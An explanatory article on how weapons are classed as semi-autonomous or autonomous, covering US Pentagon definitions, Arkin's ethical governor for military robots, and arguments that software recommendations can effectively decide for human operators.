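# Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons when the machine's recommendation determines the operator's decision

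## Who decides in an attack: the categories and what they measure

Many modern weapons carry sensors and software that find objects, track them, sort them into kinds and steer a missile towards one of them. Governments and scholars commonly call such a weapon semi-autonomous if a person decides what to attack and autonomous if the machine does. In the United States, the label also helps determine which weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before anyone may develop or field them.

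The classification is hard to apply in some cases. For example, an armed drone circles over a road, and its software marks a lorry on the operator's screen as hostile and proposes an attack. The operator has a few seconds to accept before the lorry drives out of reach, and does so. In one sense a person decided, since the drone would not have attacked without the operator's approval. But the operator saw only what the software displayed, had no time to look for anything else, and may never have refused such a proposal before. US policy counts the drone as semi-autonomous, though critics doubt that the label still means much.

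*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. Three months earlier, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) had described software built for the kind of speed that worries these witnesses.

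### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence of actions that ends in an attack the "kill chain", or the detect-to-engage sequence. It begins when a sensor detects something, say a warm shape on the road. The system tracks the shape by linking successive sightings into the path of a single object. The next step is identification, which establishes that the shape is a lorry and that it belongs to the enemy. Then someone or something selects the lorry, which means determining that this particular one is to be attacked. Somebody approves the attack, the weapon fires, and guidance steers the missile to the target.

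For a soldier with a rifle, selecting a target and approving it are hardly separate acts. They become separate in a machine nomination, when software proposes a target to a person. Much of the disagreement about such weapons is about whether the software selects the target and the operator merely approves it, or the software only identifies the target and the operator selects it by accepting the nomination.

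Machines took over some of these steps long ago. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), by a former US deputy secretary of defense, starts the American record with the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that entered combat in May 1943. It detected German submarines with underwater microphones, followed them and homed in. In the late 1950s SAGE, the air defence network of the continental United States, turned reports from scattered radars into tracks and showed operators which defences were close enough to intercept, and the operators gave the order. Later the network could send updates directly to the firing units without a person relaying them.

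Identification was the next step to shift toward machines. Some weapons compare what their sensors pick up with a library of approved targets and hold fire if nothing matches. In fighter aircraft, identification has been moving from the pilot to the computer. According to Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, an F-16 pilot has to combine readings from several sensors to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, while the newer F-35 combines the readings itself and presents the result. Denny Traas, a colonel on the Dutch defence staff, told Saxon of that result, "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know." Traas saw the benefit as not having to spend time weighing the sources.

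Machines also select some targets. The CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Each skeet uses its own laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle, then attacks it. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against aircraft and missiles at close range, carries out the whole sequence. The US Navy, quoted by Saxon, says it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target, then assesses whether it has destroyed it.

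Approval is the exception. A machine can make approval unnecessary, but it cannot supply it, because approval in this sense is a person's assent.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most familiar terms describe a person's position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, no attack happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine completes the attack after activation, and nobody can approve or stop it.

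The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) illustrates the difference with two buttons. Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, picks out targets itself but fires only if the operator presses "Confirm". Phalanx, once its crew has switched it on, fires without further permission unless the crew presses "Abort". Doing nothing therefore prevents a Patriot attack but lets a Phalanx attack go ahead, even if the crew is doing nothing because they are distracted, dead or swamped with data.

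The contrast is between modes of operation, though, rather than between machines. Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, also has an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle one target at a time. In that mode, Work explains, the operators are on the loop and can quickly take back direct control.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a common example of a weapon with nobody in or on the loop. It patrols an area from the air, detects enemy radars and destroys them, so the last human decision is to launch it. This example is disputed, because the manufacturer told Saxon in 2015 that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets, although its publicity described Harpy as detecting and attacking radars autonomously. A more recent example is the V2U, a Russian drone from 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous,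 and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator.

The loop terms are coarse. T. B. Sheridan, who studied how people work with automation, devised a finer scale of ten levels, which Saxon reproduces. At level 2 the computer offers a person the complete set of alternatives. At level 3 it narrows the set, and at level 4 it suggests a single option. At level 5, which describes the drone over the road, it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person can only veto the action before the computer takes it, and from level 7 upwards the person learns of the action afterwards, if at all. The border between "in" and "on" the loop runs between levels 5 and 6, so an operator counts as in the loop whether choosing among all the possible responses or saying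 yes or no to one.

Not everyone draws the line between the categories in the same place. Saxon's own definition of "man-on-the-loop" covers weapons whose decisions a person can "either confirm or veto", so it would include the case of the Patriot operator with the "Confirm" button.

### The US definitions

US policy mostly avoids the "loop" terms. The Pentagon set out its own categories in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and replaced it with a new version under the same title in 2023. A third version is due. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

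| Term | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | After activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" | The same, with "an operator" |
| Supervised autonomous weapon system | "Human-supervised": an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | "Operator-supervised", with the same meaning |
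| Semi-autonomous weapon system | "Intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" of a human operator's choosing | The same, with "an operator" |
| Specific target group | No definition | "A discrete group of potential targets", such as one particular tank formation, but not a class of target or a model of tank |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target or group "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target or group "for engagement" |

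In US terms, a supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, not an intermediate category. Phalanx, for example, counts as autonomous even when a sailor is ready to press the "Abort" button.

The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the removal of the word "human" in 2023 changes less than it might seem to. Human Rights Watch (2023) nonetheless found some of the amendments problematic, especially those to definitions and terms.

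Without the new entry for "specific target group", an operator could claim to have "selected" every tank of a certain model and then let the weapon search for them. It is still unclear how narrowly the operator must define the group. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm on its way to a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that anyone selected those targets in the sense the Pentagon intends.

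The change to the definition of "target selection" is more awkward, because the 2012 wording was clearer. Under that wording, selecting a lorry meant determining that it was to be attacked, which is a decision. Under the new wording, it means identifying the lorry for attack, which could mean only pointing it out, as the drone's software did before the operator touched anything. But the drafters are very unlikely to have wanted every identification to count as selection, since the same glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify "potential targets".

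### Where the two vocabularies part

Just Security treats "in the loop" as roughly equivalent to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" as the closest term for operator-supervised ones. A heat-seeking missile shows why the first match is only rough. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft, fires and turns away, and the missile steers itself. No human is in or on the loop after launch, but the missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target.

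Some missiles launch before the target is in view and lock on to it later. The Pentagon also counts these as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the operator's chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on tactics as much as on hardware. The same missile would be hard to call semi-autonomous if the crew fired it into an area where they merely expected to find something.

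With the CBU-105, a person chooses only a group of vehicles, and each skeet selects which vehicle in the group to attack. Work explains that the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group. Nobody approves the separate attacks, and Work argues that requiring approval for each one would be impractical. Only seconds pass between the release of the skeets and their attacks, so keeping a human in the loop would take 40 operators, each watching one skeet. Work also points out that the 2012 directive does not require a human in or on the loop throughout, although many people thought it did.

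Work classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target before activating it, and as autonomous if the weapon chooses the target after a person activates it. LOCAAS, a small American munition from the years after the 1991 Gulf War, was autonomous by this definition. It could search an area of 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its target library. In its last moments it would have behaved much like a skeet, but nobody would have picked out a particular group of vehicles beforehand. Developers tested it successfully, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high.

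Work's test does not settle the case of the drone over the road. The operator activates the drone, the software then nominates a target, and the operator accepts it. Whether a person chose the target again depends on whether accepting a nomination counts as choosing.

A weapon can also count as less autonomous than its technology allows because of how people choose to use it. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision once the drone has found a potential target. So the Altius reportedly works as a semi-autonomous weapon because its maker and users have chosen to operate it that way.

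### Software that recommends

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends an action, which a person may accept or reject. It may be part of a weapon, as in the drone, or run in a headquarters far from any weapon. People who use such software are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The drone's operator would show this bias by accepting a false mark on a farmer's lorry, or by failing to notice a second vehicle, full of civilians, because the software had not marked it.

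Headquarters software may fall outside the US categories because the 2023 directive applies only to weapon systems. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fall. This gap matters more as such software spreads. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports, based on Bloomberg's reading of internal documents, that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in designating targets.

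The whole dispute depends on an explicit rule for software inside a weapon. Both versions of the directive allow a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and home in at the end. The 2023 version requires "that operator control is retained over the decision to select individual targets" or groups, and the earlier version sets the same condition. Everything the drone's software did fits this list, though ranking is slightly less certain. The text mentions prioritising *selected* targets, which strictly read means ordering those the operator has already chosen. But the drafters left the list open, so it probably covers ranking candidates as well.

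The definition sets no minimum time for the operator's decision and does not require the operator to have any information beyond what the software provides. Elsewhere, the directive requires weapons in both categories to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand. On the natural reading, a drone that did not meet these requirements would still be a semi-autonomous weapon, but a badly designed one.

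Saxon, writing about the 2012 text, thought the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons was becoming "a distinction without a difference". How far that is true depends on what counts as operator control. The drone's operator has full control if control means that no attack happens unless a person presses the button. But if it means being able to reach a different conclusion from the software's, an operator with a few seconds and no independent view of the lorry has very little.

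## The case for military robots with built-in ethical constraints

Leaving an operator less room to disagree with a machine could be an improvement if the machine's rules are better than the operator's judgement. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has developed this idea in detail, proposing armed robots whose software contains the laws of war and blocks attacks that would break them.

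In a short statement published by The World (2013), Arkin said the research assumes that warfare is inevitable and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems in it. Arkin thinks that the vast majority of soldiers do their best, but that battles now often move too fast for people to make fully informed and rational decisions about lethal force. On this view, a robot only has to do less unlawful harm than the soldiers it replaces.

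A robot could do better than a human soldier partly because it has no life to protect. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) point out in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that soldiers who kill civilians commonly plead self-defence. Designers can make a robot hold fire until it has identified a target with more certainty, even if the enemy may destroy it first. Arkin et al. admit that nothing guarantees designers will do so, but contend that a robot must put civilian lives above its own survival to count as ethical.

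Remotely piloted drones offer much of this advantage without autonomy, since their operators are also in no physical danger and can risk losing the aircraft. The stronger part of the argument is that a robot feels no anger after the death of a friend, and that software can check a list of rules when a person would have no time to.

### The survey of soldiers

For evidence of how soldiers behave under stress, Arkin relies on a mental health survey that the US Army surgeon general's office chartered. Its fieldwork in Iraq ran from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* describes it as the first in its series to cover battlefield ethics.

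Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, gives the main results:

- 10 percent of the soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property when it was not necessary.
- Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect.
- More than a third thought the rules should allow torture to save the life of a fellow soldier or Marine.
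- Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that anger was a normal reaction to seeing friends killed and that the troops had not acted on such thoughts. Her second claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth who reported doing so.

Still, the survey supports Arkin less directly than it may seem to. The team defined mistreatment as stealing from a noncombatant, damaging property needlessly, or hitting or kicking someone. None of these is a decision to fire a weapon, which is what Arkin's software governs. The question about respect can also be read in different ways. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reproduces its wording, which referred to "all noncombatants", so some people may have disagreed because they had a few individuals in mind.

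The link between stress and conduct is more useful to Arkin. According to The Christian Science Monitor, The New York Times read the survey results as showing that repeated and extended tours make troops angrier and more likely to lash out at civilians. That makes it plausible that a machine immune to anger would behave better. But the survey contains no evidence about machines, so it can show only that human conduct could be better.

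### How the ethical governor works

In 2006 Arkin proposed a three-part project to the US Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. The first year was for a survey of opinion about lethal robots, the second for design and the third for a prototype. Arkin described the design in a 117-page technical report in 2007. In the report's conclusion, quoted by Schneier (2008) in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

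The central component is the ethical governor, which checks a proposed attack against coded legal and ethical rules and blocks it if it fails. The name comes from James Watt's governor, the device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions, called the behavioural controller, and the hardware that carries them out. It works as follows:

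1. The behavioural controller sends the governor a proposed action, such as bombing a group of vehicles.
2. The governor turns data from the robot's sensors, its mission orders and outside intelligence into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the area where the mission allows attacks. Each identification comes with a certainty score. If the score is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
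3. The governor compares the statements with every active prohibition. Some prohibitions come from the laws of war and stay in force on all missions, while others come from the rules of engagement, a commander's orders about when troops may use force. One violation is enough to block the attack.
4. If the attack violates no prohibition, the governor looks for an obligation in the rules of engagement that requires it. Without one, the robot does not fire.
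5. The governor then searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. It compares the expected harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance, and blocks the attack if no option falls within the limit.

The design also has a formal notation. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the action that the robot is about to carry out, and P_l-unethical for the set of all unethical lethal actions. The governor has to ensure that, for every ρ,

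ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

The robot may not take any action in the set of unethical lethal actions. If the controller proposes one, the governor substitutes the "null response", so the robot does not fire.

To decide whether an attack belongs to the set, the governor uses a set of prohibitions, C_Forbidden, and a set of obligations, C_Obligate. Each constraint has a condition that is either true or false. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the conditions of the prohibitions, and o₁, o₂ and so on those of the obligations, steps 2 to 4 amount to this test:

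(λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ (o₁ ∨ o₂ ∨ …)

Here λ is the robot's certainty about the target and τ is the threshold. The line means that the robot is certain enough, no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation does. For example, the condition of one prohibition is true whenever the robot has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark.

The governor is stricter than the law because it lets the robot fire only when it has an obligation to, while the law permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters in many situations where nothing requires it. Arkin and colleagues consider permission alone inadequate. They want someone to have stated in advance exactly which targets the robot must attack, because this makes it easier to say who is responsible for a death. But a robot that is obliged to fire, and not prohibited from firing, cannot spare an enemy out of pity as a soldier may.

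### A convoy between a hospital and a block of flats

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in 2009 with a simulated drone sent to find and destroy enemy forces. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It identifies a small enemy convoy that has a hospital to its west, a crowded block of flats to its north and a parked taxi to its south.

For the demonstration, the researchers had set the behavioural controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so it proposes an attack at once. The governor confirms that the convoy is inside the permitted area and that the drone has identified it with enough certainty. It then checks the prohibitions, which include attacks outside the mission's boundaries and attacks on cultural property or hospitals. None applies to the convoy itself, but one obligation does: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The attack therefore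 passes the logical test.

The governor next weighs the expected harm. It starts with the weapon most likely to succeed, the GBU-12, which in the simulation has a 90 percent chance of destroying such a convoy, compared with 20 percent for a Hellfire. It rejects release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because that would violate a prohibition. The researchers had rated the target's importance at 2 on a scale of 5, which allows only low collateral damage, so the governor also rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the flats. It then finds a position that spares both buildings. Anyone in the taxi might die, but the expected harm is within the limit, so the governor clears the attack.

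The logic is easy to follow, which is one of the design's strengths, but the result depends on numbers that the researchers acknowledged making up for the demonstration. If they had rated the convoy 1 instead of 2, the table would have allowed no collateral damage, and the possible death in the taxi would have blocked the attack. A person has to make most of the moral judgement before the mission, when choosing the rating.

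In another scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the attack. The scenario re-enacts a 2006 event in which people made the same decision without a governor. The US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, according to the headline of a press report that Arkin and colleagues cite.

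### What the operator accepts before a mission

A frequent objection to autonomous weapons is that if one committed a war crime, nobody could fairly be blamed for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that this makes their use unethical. Arkin and colleagues answer that people can explicitly accept responsibility beforehand, and they designed a component, the responsibility advisor, to ensure that this happens.

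The operator logs on with a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and chooses a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor then displays the mission's obligations one at a time. Each comes with an explanation and past cases from the news that raise similar ethical issues, and the operator must accept each before going on. The operator does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since their training. The operator then types their name to accept final responsibility, and the advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

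The designers assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code, as well as to the operator. This at least gives an investigator a list of people to question. But the procedure may not ensure that these people understand what they are accepting, because someone can tick a series of boxes without thinking, and a person who has accepted a general rule may not foresee the attack it leads to.

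### What the operator may override

During the mission, the governor sets a variable called "permission to fire" to true or false. An operator's override reverses either setting (a logical "exclusive or").

| Governor's setting | Operator does nothing | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | The weapon cannot fire | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | The robot fires | The weapon cannot fire |

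Although the logic is symmetrical, the safeguards differ. The operator can stop an attack instantly and alone from the console, without first reading an explanation. Arkin and colleagues compare this to an emergency stop.

Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must each send a separate coded authorisation to allow an attack that the governor has blocked. The system first shows the operator every prohibition that the attack appears to violate, with the reasoning and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator must acknowledge and check off each one. Once the override takes effect, the system logs it and immediately notifies higher authorities. The design also calls for a message to legal counsel, both inside the US military and at what the paper calls "International Authorities". The description of the emergency stop does not include any such notifications.

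Arkin and his co-authors were unsure whether to allow this kind of override. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they accept that a commander might have to break the laws of war when catastrophe is imminent, and they want only people to be able to make that decision. But they also write that it may be wise to leave the option out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

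The table entry in which the operator does nothing and the robot fires matters most for classifying the weapon, because nobody has to approve an attack once the governor has cleared it. Under the US definitions, such a robot is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with the operator on the loop. Arkin's group also calls it autonomous. In their terms, it becomes an "extension of the warfighter" when people override the governor's block and take all responsibility for what follows.

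### Warning, blocking and proposing

An ethical robot can warn the operator, block an attack or propose one, but discussions often treat these three functions as one. Suppose the drone from the previous section has detected the lorry, and there is a clinic nearby. If the drone warns, it displays a message about the clinic but still lets the operator fire. If it blocks, it disables the trigger. If it proposes, it marks the lorry as a target and prompts the operator to approve an attack.

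Warnings, blocks and proposed targets affect the operator's choice differently, and errors in them harm different people. An operator who has time to check can disregard a mistaken warning. If the machine mistakenly blocks a shot, soldiers whom the shot would have protected could die, so holding fire is not always safe. And if a drone wrongly proposes an attack on a farmer's lorry, the operator may kill someone they would otherwise never have considered attacking.

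Arkin's architecture has all three functions, but in different parts. The behavioural controller proposes attacks to the governor, not to a person, and the governor can block them. If a person takes direct control and is about to fire in violation of a constraint, the system displays the violation as a warning, and the operator must pull the trigger a second time to fire. The system can also warn the operator that there is no obligation to fire.

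The distinction matters because the best defence of built-in constraints applies only to blocking. If engineers add a governor to the drone over the road, the drone still cannot fire until its operator presses a button. The governor can block an attack that its rules forbid, but it cannot start one. Every killing therefore still needs a human choice, and the operator can refuse to fire just as before. On this argument, the governor does not make the drone an autonomous weapon, just as a safety catch does not make a rifle one.

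This description of the mechanism is correct, but it does not cover the robot that Arkin's group designed, where a cleared attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it, or a drone that also proposes targets. Some critics think that constraints make semi-autonomous weapons harder to distinguish from autonomous ones, even if the operator has to press the button. Their case is weakest for a governor that only blocks attacks, since the operator can always decline to fire.

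### Cleared shots and mistaken rules

A governor probably influences the operator even when it does not block an attack, although the defence assumes otherwise. An operator who knows that the software stops unlawful attacks has a reason to treat a working trigger as a sign that the attack is lawful. If the operator then spends less time looking at the lorry, the governor has changed the decision without removing any option. Experiments on automated advice could show how often operators react this way.

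Arkin's version of the ethical governor would make operators more likely to follow its recommendation, because it clears an attack only if some obligation requires it. A clearance therefore means that the robot ought to fire under the coded rules, not just that it may. If an operator stops an attack, the system also shows which obligations they are neglecting. The operator can still stop the attack first and read the list later, but may hesitate if they expect to explain the decision to a superior. Engineers could reduce this pressure by leaving the obligations out of weapons that a person fires, and by telling operators plainly what the governor does not check.

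The governor does not independently check what the target is. Arkin's group describes it as a way to force a "second opinion" before an attack, but it gets much of its information from the same sensors and recognition software as the controller that proposed the attack. If that software has mistaken the farmer's lorry for a military one, the governor will probably start from the same mistake and then correctly check whether the robot may attack a military lorry. Outside intelligence about that lorry, if there is any, might expose the error. The researchers acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of their work, though they believed it would become possible.

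The rules can also be wrong, even if the robot has accurate information. Someone has to write the rules of engagement clearly, and someone else has to translate them into conditions a computer can evaluate. Arkin and colleagues note that badly written or badly conveyed rules have already contributed to unnecessary deaths of soldiers and to violations of the laws of war. They also say the constraints in their prototype would not necessarily capture everything a real battlefield requires. For a term such as "close to a cultural landmark", a programmer has to pick a distance, which will be too short for some attacks and too long for others. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is even harder, because lawyers and commanders can disagree about a case even when they have all the facts.

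Coded rules have the advantage that people can inspect, test and correct them before a mission, which they cannot do with a soldier's state of mind. For the same reason, Arkin's group kept opaque machine learning out of the ethical components. Their "ethical adaptor" revises the constraints based on experience, but only between missions, and the operator receives an explanation of each change. However, a mistake in the rules affects every robot with the same software, whereas a soldier's misreading of an order may affect only one unit.

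The tests so far do not show whether the benefits outweigh these problems. The governor's 2009 demonstration ran entirely in MissionLab, a simulator from Arkin's own laboratory, and used hypothetical weapon data. To test the responsibility advisor, Arkin and colleagues had an experimenter play a newcomer logging on and preparing two missions. The advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions, but the test did not measure whether it made users more likely to obey the law. The team planned further experiments on that question.

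Later work moved partly away from weapons. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) argues that robots in eldercare and childcare also need ways to enforce moral standards, and Arkin told Robohub that the architecture was always meant to be general. The argument for armed robots depends on whether robots with a governor would carry out fewer unlawful attacks than trained soldiers in the same situations. Neither of the 2009 tests attempted that comparison.

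## The argument that an enforced decision makes the weapon autonomous in practice

A governor that reduced unlawful attacks could still leave the operator with less to decide. Lambèr Royakkers, of Eindhoven University of Technology, and Rinie van Est argued in 2010 that this would happen to "cubicle warriors", their name for soldiers who control armed robots from a computer screen far from the battlefield. They returned to the argument in a 2015 review of robots in the home, health care, traffic, policing and the army.

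In 2010 they focused mainly on blame and concluded that nobody can reasonably hold cubicle warriors responsible for their decisions. In 2015 they added that ethical governors "might blur the line between non-autonomous and autonomous systems". Semi-autonomous weapons are on the non-autonomous side of that line. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, repeated the claim with "semi-autonomous" in place of "non-autonomous".

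### The steps of the argument

Royakkers and van Est do not number their premises, but their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Engineers can build moral rules into a robot, and the rules then steer what its operator does.
2. Operators come to rely on the robot and feel less accountable, because they can tell themselves that it made the decision.
3. Their job changes from controlling the robot to monitoring it, so a person who was in the loop is now only on the loop.
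4. People who believe they have little control tend to go along with decisions, even unethical or harmful ones.
5. The robot therefore mainly determines the operator's decision, or even enforces it.
6. If the robot determines the decision, it is hard to distinguish the weapon from one that needs no operator.

The 2010 paper also describes two pressures that do not depend on moral rules. Screens may show operators an abstract picture of the battlefield, and robots may work too fast for people to think.

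The argument depends largely on what "enforces" means. A machine enforces a decision when it determines what the operator decides, either because the operator cannot choose otherwise, as when the trigger is disabled, or because the operator could but in practice does not, as when they approve every nomination without looking.

### Building morality into machines

The idea of building moral rules into devices comes from the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis, who called in the 1990s for what is now known as the moralization of technology. He thought that telling people how to behave was not enough. A car that will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt is a simple example of such a device. Royakkers and van Est, who also draw on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, apply the idea to weapons. An army could give a robot the task of preventing violations of the rules of engagement, instead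 of relying only on soldiers to follow them.

A robot that steers its operator doesn't necessarily select the targets, because a device can take away one choice and leave the more important ones to its user. Critics of Achterhuis object that people steered in this way merely do what the designers wanted, without choosing to. That fairly describes some drivers when they put on their seat belts, but their cars don't decide where to go.

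Royakkers and van Est's weapons example is milder than the car example. A robot analyses its camera images, finds that the operator is about to attack non-combatants, and advises against shooting. The operator can ignore the advice. If the advice is correct, the operator has also learned something important about the target and is better able to decide.

They also expect future robots to refuse orders that the governor classes as illegal or unethical, but a refusal, like the advice, cannot make anyone kill.

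The 2015 review has a more troubling example that involves no moral rules. The Intercept had reported that the US military and the CIA often chose drone targets from phone-tracking data. According to a former drone operator, they would locate a suspect's handset or SIM card and strike whoever they believed was using it, without confirming the person's identity through sources on the ground. The operator said that innocent people had "absolutely" died as a result.

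The person who fires in such a strike can hardly tell who is holding the phone, so this case is closer to an enforced decision than a warning about civilians is. However, officials ordered strikes without confirming the target's identity, though the technology did not prevent anyone from confirming it. The example is therefore at least as much about policy as about machines.

### Advice, pressure and compulsion

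Royakkers and van Est move quickly from a robot that advises to one that enforces. In between are systems that leave the operator free to disagree but make it difficult. The drone over the road could influence its operator in any of these ways:

| Influence | What the software does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Marks the lorry as hostile and recommends an attack | Accept or refuse, risking only a mistake |
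| Pressure | Starts a ten-second countdown, or reports each refusal to a superior | Refuse, but in haste or at some personal cost |
| Compulsion | Attacks regardless of the operator's answer, or disables the trigger | Nothing that would change the outcome |

A weapon is not autonomous in practice merely because a machine advises its operator. A platoon leader who follows a scout's advice has still made a decision, even if the scout is nearly always right and the leader nearly always agrees.

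If a drone will attack a lorry whatever its operator presses, the operator has no part in selecting the target, and the drone is already an autonomous weapon under the US definitions. That is enough to make the argument's case, so the points about how the operator feels and what students say in surveys are unnecessary.

The argument therefore matters most for weapons that put their operators under pressure. At some point the pressure may be so strong that the operator's approval no longer means anything. One way to find that point is to keep the recommendation the same and imagine different things on the screen. For example, the software recommends attacking the lorry, and the operator sees soldiers loading crates into it, a farmer loading sheep, or children climbing out of the back. The recommendation has determined the decision if the operator would approve the attack in all three cases,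 but not if seeing the children would lead the operator to refuse.

The proportion of recommendations that operators accept is not enough to show whether a weapon is autonomous in practice. An operator might approve 99 out of 100 because the software is usually right, and catch the one that is wrong, or might approve 99 without looking and refuse one by accident.

Royakkers and van Est propose no such test. The argument's biggest weakness is probably that their phrase "mainly determined or even enforced" covers everything from strong influence to complete control, while only the far end of that range makes a weapon hard to distinguish from an autonomous one.

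### The moral buffer

Royakkers and van Est rely on Cummings (2006), *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, for the claim that operators feel less accountable. Mary Cummings, then an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" between people and their actions, letting them feel that the machine made the decision. A moral buffer is an object or process, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes moral disengagement easier. Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for switching off the self-reproach that normally keeps people from doing wrong.

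Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. But Cummings feared that, because its predictions had been consistently accurate, overworked staff would start to treat its recommendation as the default, and could then say that the computer had decided to turn off life support. APACHE would have become the decision-maker through habit, without anyone giving it new authority. Royakkers and van Est fear something very similar for weapons.

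Cummings's 2006 paper is about decision-support systems, mainly in weapons and medicine, though they write as if it made this point about ethical governors. It presents the moral buffer as a possibility, and its evidence is indirect. It cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a stranger. Seventy percent refused when they could see the stranger, but only 35 percent refused when the stranger was out of sight. The paper also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. Milgram's result is about distance and authority, and the interviews are about opinions. Neither involved an operator deciding whether to accept an automated recommendation.

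It isn't obvious that a governor would act as a buffer. A warning that there are children near the lorry makes the operator more aware of the consequences of firing. A buffer is more likely to form when the governor gives no warning.

*Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), a US Navy officer's article on teams of people and machines, argues for the opposite effect, that operators may feel responsible even for what an autonomous weapon does on its own. Alexander compares them to a company commander, who cannot control each marine in battle but still feels the weight of what the marines do. Alexander also draws on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool in use act together as a single "collective". On this view, operators could suffer lasting damage to their conscience from a killing they did not choose. Alexander describes the article as a theoretical exploration,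 so it offers a rival prediction rather than a refutation.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing these ideas. 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, the software greyed out actions it had classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a bad outcome to judge.

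Participants with a single option felt less responsible than the rest, and felt that they had understood less and had less to do with the crash. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. The groups also did not differ in how responsible they held the developer, so participants who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the developer.

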